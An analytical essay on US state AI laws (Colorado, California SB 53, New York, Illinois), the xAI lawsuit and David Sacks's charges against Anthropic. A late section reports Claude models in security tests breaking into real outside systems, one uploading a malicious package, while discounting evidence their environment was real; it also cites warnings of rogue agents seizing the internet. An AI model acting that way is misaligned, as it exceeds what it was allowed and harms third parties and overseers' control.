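In January 2026, on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), State Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who sponsored the act, described its core as "basically a disclosure and transparency bill" with risk assessments and a duty to do no harm. He said of the companies that the act was "really asking them to try". Only the attorney general could enforce it. A company that met its requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, and one that found and fixed a violation had a defense if it also followed a recognized risk-management framework.

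These protections make it less likely that a company would have had to distort its model to be safe. But Rodriguez's description is somewhat mild, because a duty of reasonable care requires more than disclosure. He also said he hoped to "incorporate more liability" as the technology advanced, so developers had some reason to expect a stricter law.

Civil rights advocates support these laws because software can discriminate without anyone intending it. A tool trained on an employer's past decisions may repeat the bias in them. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Advocates want companies to check for such bias because rejected applicants could rarely discover it themselves. They would say the bias lies in the model's uncorrected output, which Sacks treats as neutral, rather than in the laws.

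Polis signed the act "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024). Within weeks he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called the bill "really problematic", and the legislature, unable to agree on changes, postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026. According to Thierer's House testimony, Polis also called on Congress to preempt state AI laws, including Colorado's, and endorsed the idea of a moratorium.

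Sacks could therefore cite Polis, the Democrat who signed the act, in support of preemption. But apart from his remark about intent, Polis mostly complained that compliance would be complicated and that a patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation. He did not say that the act would make AI "woke".

### The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs

Opponents also used an economic forecast against the act. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, cited a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank, that the act would cost Colorado 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030. The institute also predicted that the act would lower the state's productivity by 1 percent.

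The Chamber drew on the institute's method to estimate what the same rules would do nationwide. It put an assumed effect of the law into a commercial model of the economy, which calculated the jobs lost. When the Chamber assumed that small businesses' investment in AI would slow by 0.17 percent, it estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs. When it assumed a 1 percent fall in productivity, it estimated losses of as many as 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption. Even an accurate forecast would support Sacks's argument about cost rather than his argument about bias.

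### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. It said that it had designed Grok to follow evidence without regard to political correctness, and that Colorado wanted to make it promote the state's views, on racial justice in particular. It argued that this was compelled speech under the First Amendment. It also claimed that the act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied equal protection of the laws. Each violation could cost $20,000.

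The speech claim is stronger for a chatbot's written answers than for a score an employer uses to reject people, because discrimination law has always applied to hiring decisions, even when employers express them in words. The act also said it imposed no obligation that infringed freedom of speech. That clause would have helped xAI less than it seems, because a company relying on an exemption had to prove it qualified.

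The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on equal protection rather than on the First Amendment or interstate commerce, the grounds Sacks had favored. One reason may be that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an automatic right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The judge let the government in under that act, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

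According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the government argued that the act both compelled and authorized discrimination. The first claim resembles Sacks's argument about a DEI layer. The reasoning is that employers who had to watch for disparities would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The act's text required no such calibration, so this is a prediction about how nervous companies would behave.

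The second claim concerned an exemption in the act's definition of discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) described it as a carveout for discriminatory algorithms that advance "diversity", and xAI's complaint described it similarly. Both left out part of the sentence, which made the exemption seem broader than it was. It covered the use of AI for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An employer could have used AI to find more women to invite to apply, but the exemption did not expressly allow the employer to prefer them when hiring. The government still had an argument, because the state was approving some uses of race and sex while penalizing others.

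No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27, with Weiser's agreement, a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request.

### The replacement law

CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Polis signed the replacement on May 14 and that it had broad support from both parties. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "algorithmic discrimination", along with the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the exemption for diversity. An employer must still tell applicants that it is using an automated tool. If the tool materially influences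 a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable".

The legislature also dealt with Sacks's point about unforeseeable uses. A developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, configured or contracted its system for consequential decisions. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them. That policy no longer has to mention discriminatory or harmful content.

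Developers can still be liable for discrimination. Under the new law, a rejected applicant may use Colorado's existing discrimination laws to sue both the employer and the developer, and the court must divide the fault between them. The developer is responsible only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. In the hiring example, the 60-to-40 gap could still lead to a lawsuit, but the new law would not require either company to look for it.

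The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting the rules. The court's pause also covers this law, so Weiser's office could not enforce it immediately. If the state adopted the rules on the deadline, xAI would have until January 29 to ask for an injunction. xAI had not asked for one by mid-November, according to the docket, and it may need to rewrite its complaint because much of what it challenged is gone.

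### How far the rewrite vindicates Sacks

Colorado removed most of what Sacks had criticized, and its leading Democrats had conceded that the original act needed fixing. He was also right that the act could apply to general-purpose models in ways their developers would find hard to manage. But nothing suggests that the legislature accepted his claim about ideology. Because the act never took effect, nobody can say whether developers would have built a DEI layer to comply with it.

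It is also unclear how much the federal pressure contributed to the change. The order and the lawsuit gave Colorado more reason to act, and the new law passed within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention. But the effort to revise the act began in 2024, and Rodriguez was already discussing a rewrite with Axios Denver in March 2026, before xAI sued, according to the Rocky Mountain Voice. Colorado also made the change itself, without preemption by Congress.

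A national standard might not favor Sacks's position. Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, has promoted an AI Civil Rights Act that would restrict disparate impact by algorithms nationwide. Her party will soon control Congress, though Trump could veto such a bill.

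## The argument against frontier safety laws in California and New York

SB 53 contains no rules on discrimination, so Sacks makes a different case against it. He says that startups will be overwhelmed by reporting requirements as other states copy it, and he accuses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of spreading fear to get such laws passed. These claims are independent, because the motives of a law's supporters don't determine whether it is sensible or how much it costs to comply with.

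Sacks became more critical of SB 53 itself over two months. On the *All-In* podcast in October 2025, he reportedly said that the law wasn't bad on its own, but that problems would start when every state had its own version. MeriTalk reported that he compared America unfavorably with the European Union, saying, "We're gonna have 50." In December he told Hewitt that SB 53 was "burdensome in and of itself", but didn't say which of its duties he meant. He predicted an "absolute morass" of reports to fifty regulators with fifty definitions and fifty deadlines. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) reported that he was still unsure that same week whether the administration should target California.

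Sacks has said very little about New York's RAISE Act. On the October podcast he singled out California and Colorado, and he didn't mention the act when he spoke to Hewitt three days before Hochul signed it. His complaint about fifty sets of reports would apply to the act. Industry groups have campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, but those campaigns are not evidence of what Sacks thinks of it.

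### What the laws require

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The two groups have very different duties under the law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

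Any frontier developer that releases a model must post basic facts about it, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

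Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, what they do when they find them and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. But each company writes its own framework, and the law doesn't let the state block a release.

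Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex, and replaced the 2025 text. Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. They differ in other ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
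|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
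| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Three regulators so far

In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* also listed only three states with frontier laws. Those states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. Like the June draft bill in Congress, each sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

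The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that California, New York and Illinois had in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. In June 2025, experts advising Governor Newsom had already argued that well-aimed rules in California could "avoid a patchwork approach" by giving other states a blueprint, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*.

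Sacks was more nearly right about deadlines. Suppose a developer sees signs on Monday that its model has caused a serious incident, and it investigates for a week before it is certain. If it then reports at once, it meets California's deadline and probably New York's. It may have missed Illinois's, which runs from when the company has good reason to believe the incident happened. The company can avoid the problem by reporting early to all three agencies. This adds some work, but less than the Illinois audit does, and little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

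Even specialists can lose track of the differences between the state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, that New York's law has a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures appear to come from the version that New York had repealed in March.

California's emergency office may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Those developers wouldn't have to send the reports to California. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois requires the federal standard to include audits as rigorous as its own. The federal government could therefore cut much of the duplicate reporting without preempting state laws, but it would have to adopt a standard first,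 and the states would decide whether it was good enough.

### Two startups

Sacks told Hewitt that "little tech" would get tangled up in these rules. But a ten-person company that sells legal research software built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, would owe no reports under any of the three laws, because it hasn't trained a model and so isn't a frontier developer. The model's developer might still pass on some of its compliance costs.

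The laws are harder to defend when a startup modifies a very large open model. Suppose another company trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and released it for anyone to download. The startup then fine-tunes it, training it a little further on its own data, with 10^22 operations, or about 1/30,000 of the original computing. But SB 53 counts computing from "the original training run" as well as from the fine-tuning, so the modified model is over the threshold.

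It is less clear whether the startup is a frontier developer. The startup could argue that the law covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and that it used almost none. The state could answer that the law expressly counts the original run. The wording allows both readings, and New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them.

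If the startup lost that argument, it would have to post the basic facts about its model, report critical safety incidents and tell its safety staff about their rights. It would not need a safety framework, and the $1 million fines would not apply, although an employee could sue it for retaliation. These duties are unlikely to cripple a company, but they could apply to a very small one because of computing that someone else paid for. That is hard to reconcile with the aim in Wiener's bill of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

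Some startups could also grow large enough to face the heavier duties. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue. The magazine responded that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral had each raised billions of dollars and might reach that threshold soon. Companies of that size can afford lawyers, but they are also the new competitors that a law designed for today's leading companies might slow down.

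### The charge against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, Sacks replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had just published a talk about the future of AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

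The charge is true only if Anthropic was the main force behind the laws, gains from them at the expense of smaller companies, and exaggerated the danger to get them passed.

The history of SB 53 doesn't fit well with Sacks's claim about Anthropic's responsibility for state AI laws. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, after Newsom had vetoed his tougher safety bill, SB 1047. A California Legislature bill analysis lists the official sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, and the bill's findings cite the report of Newsom's expert group. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill only on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said in its endorsement that Washington should handle frontier safety but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus" there. Most of the other state AI laws that year covered subjects such as deepfakes, which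 had little to do with Anthropic's warnings.

Anthropic did have some influence on the bill. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, it was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company had proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million. This is direct evidence of Anthropic's influence, but the exemption spared smaller companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $7 billion, so the full duties applied to it.

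Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that simple rules with thresholds could help the whole industry. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". His argument applies to startups that build on Claude, but less to those that compete with it or build on free open models.

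Sacks could argue that SB 53 benefits Anthropic because it costs the company little and forces less open competitors to catch up. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the law would formalize what it and many other developers already did. It also said the law would create a level playing field by stopping companies from cutting back on safety to compete. The law could both benefit Anthropic and protect the public.

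In July 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign an open letter against restricting open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Restrictions could help companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does, and would hurt startups that fine-tune open ones. But declining to sign a letter is not the same as lobbying for restrictions, and Google and OpenAI, which both signed, also sell closed models.

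State politicians answer the accusation by blaming the federal government. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Bores has blamed federal inaction for the patchwork of state laws, and Nathan Calvin of Encode has questioned the motives of companies that lobby against state rules.

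### Critics who want stricter laws

Some people who fear AI far more than Sacks does also accuse Anthropic of acting in its own interest. The signatories of the November 2026 MisAnthropic Statement charged that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They included the safety researchers Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, as well as Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous campaigner for faster AI development. Hendrycks wrote that several safety groups had privately agreed but feared for their relationships or funding if they signed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If he is right, advocacy groups' sponsorship of SB 53 doesn't fully answer Sacks, because Anthropic may have influence over some of those groups.

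Safety critics, though, make the opposite complaint about Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a post that accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Defenders of the company reply that it was moving SB 1047 toward a version that could pass. On either account, Anthropic wanted a milder SB 1047 than the bill's sponsors did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was the main cause of a regulatory frenzy. Other companies lobbied too, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that pressure from the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

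### "Science fiction" and the incidents of 2026

Hewitt asked Sacks in December 2025 whether civilizations inevitably destroy themselves with their technology, and mentioned Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Sacks replied that this was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He compared chatbots to "a better web search" and said they had no minds of their own and could not set their own objectives. He accepted that AI has military uses but thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was badly overstretched.

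Nine months later, the warnings had become much louder. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Trump rejected calls for more oversight. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. He also suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had helped set off the alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

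The alarm extended beyond Anthropic. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that workers at several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown in July, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he supported pacing the technology. Sacks might answer that all the large companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out, but that charge is broader than the one he made in 2025 and needs its own evidence.

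There had also been real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

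These cases support part of what Sacks told Hewitt, since nothing in them resembles Skynet. The models were carrying out hacking tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that they had tried to hide what they did. But his reassurance rested on the idea that a system without its own goals stays within what its users intend, and these models went beyond that. "A better web search" is also a poor description of software that can break into a company. Amodei's six-month forecast can't be judged yet because the six months haven't passed.

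SB 53 probably did not require reports of incidents like these. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception is reportable only if the model uses it against its developer's controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a cyberattack must come from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Because the definition mostly applies after people are hurt, it would rarely give legislators the early warning they wanted of a model escaping its test environment.

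Sacks's sharper reply to the calls for a slowdown was that laboratories don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) summarized it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic. According to a *New York Times* essay that Hashim and colleagues quote, some of its employees were asking in November whether it should stop training better models even if competitors continued, and Amodei rejected the idea. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful one, and competitors who agree to stop together may face antitrust problems. That is an argument for common rules, but it doesn't show that fifty states should write them.

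### The bills that followed

Sacks told Hewitt that Wiener had "17 more bills ready to go" and that California would keep adding to its AI laws. AI companies had made a similar prediction before SB 53 passed. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that OpenAI had warned legislators they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 environmental law, began as a review requirement and came to obstruct housing and other construction.

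California has moved a long way in that direction. In 2026 Newsom signed two bills, neither of them Wiener's. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18 the state published recommendations for much stronger rules (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

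These are still proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on them with the legislature in January and rejected the idea that companies can "grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, urged the state to turn them into law.

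Sacks was right that California would go further than SB 53, but his explanation is less secure. The experts who advised Newsom in 2025 had avoided proposing a shutdown power, and Newsom had vetoed a bill containing one the year before. He returned to the idea in September 2026 amid alarm over the test incidents, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Newsom's change of course after models broke out of their tests looks more like a response to events than the automatic growth of a bureaucracy, though Sacks would call it a response to panic.

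Sacks's claims about burden would also be stronger against the proposals than they are against SB 53. The proposals call for baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. If legislators took that phrase literally, a company that only fine-tunes models could lose the protection that the revenue threshold now gives it. A shutdown order would also have effects outside California, because a developer can't stop training a model for Californians alone.
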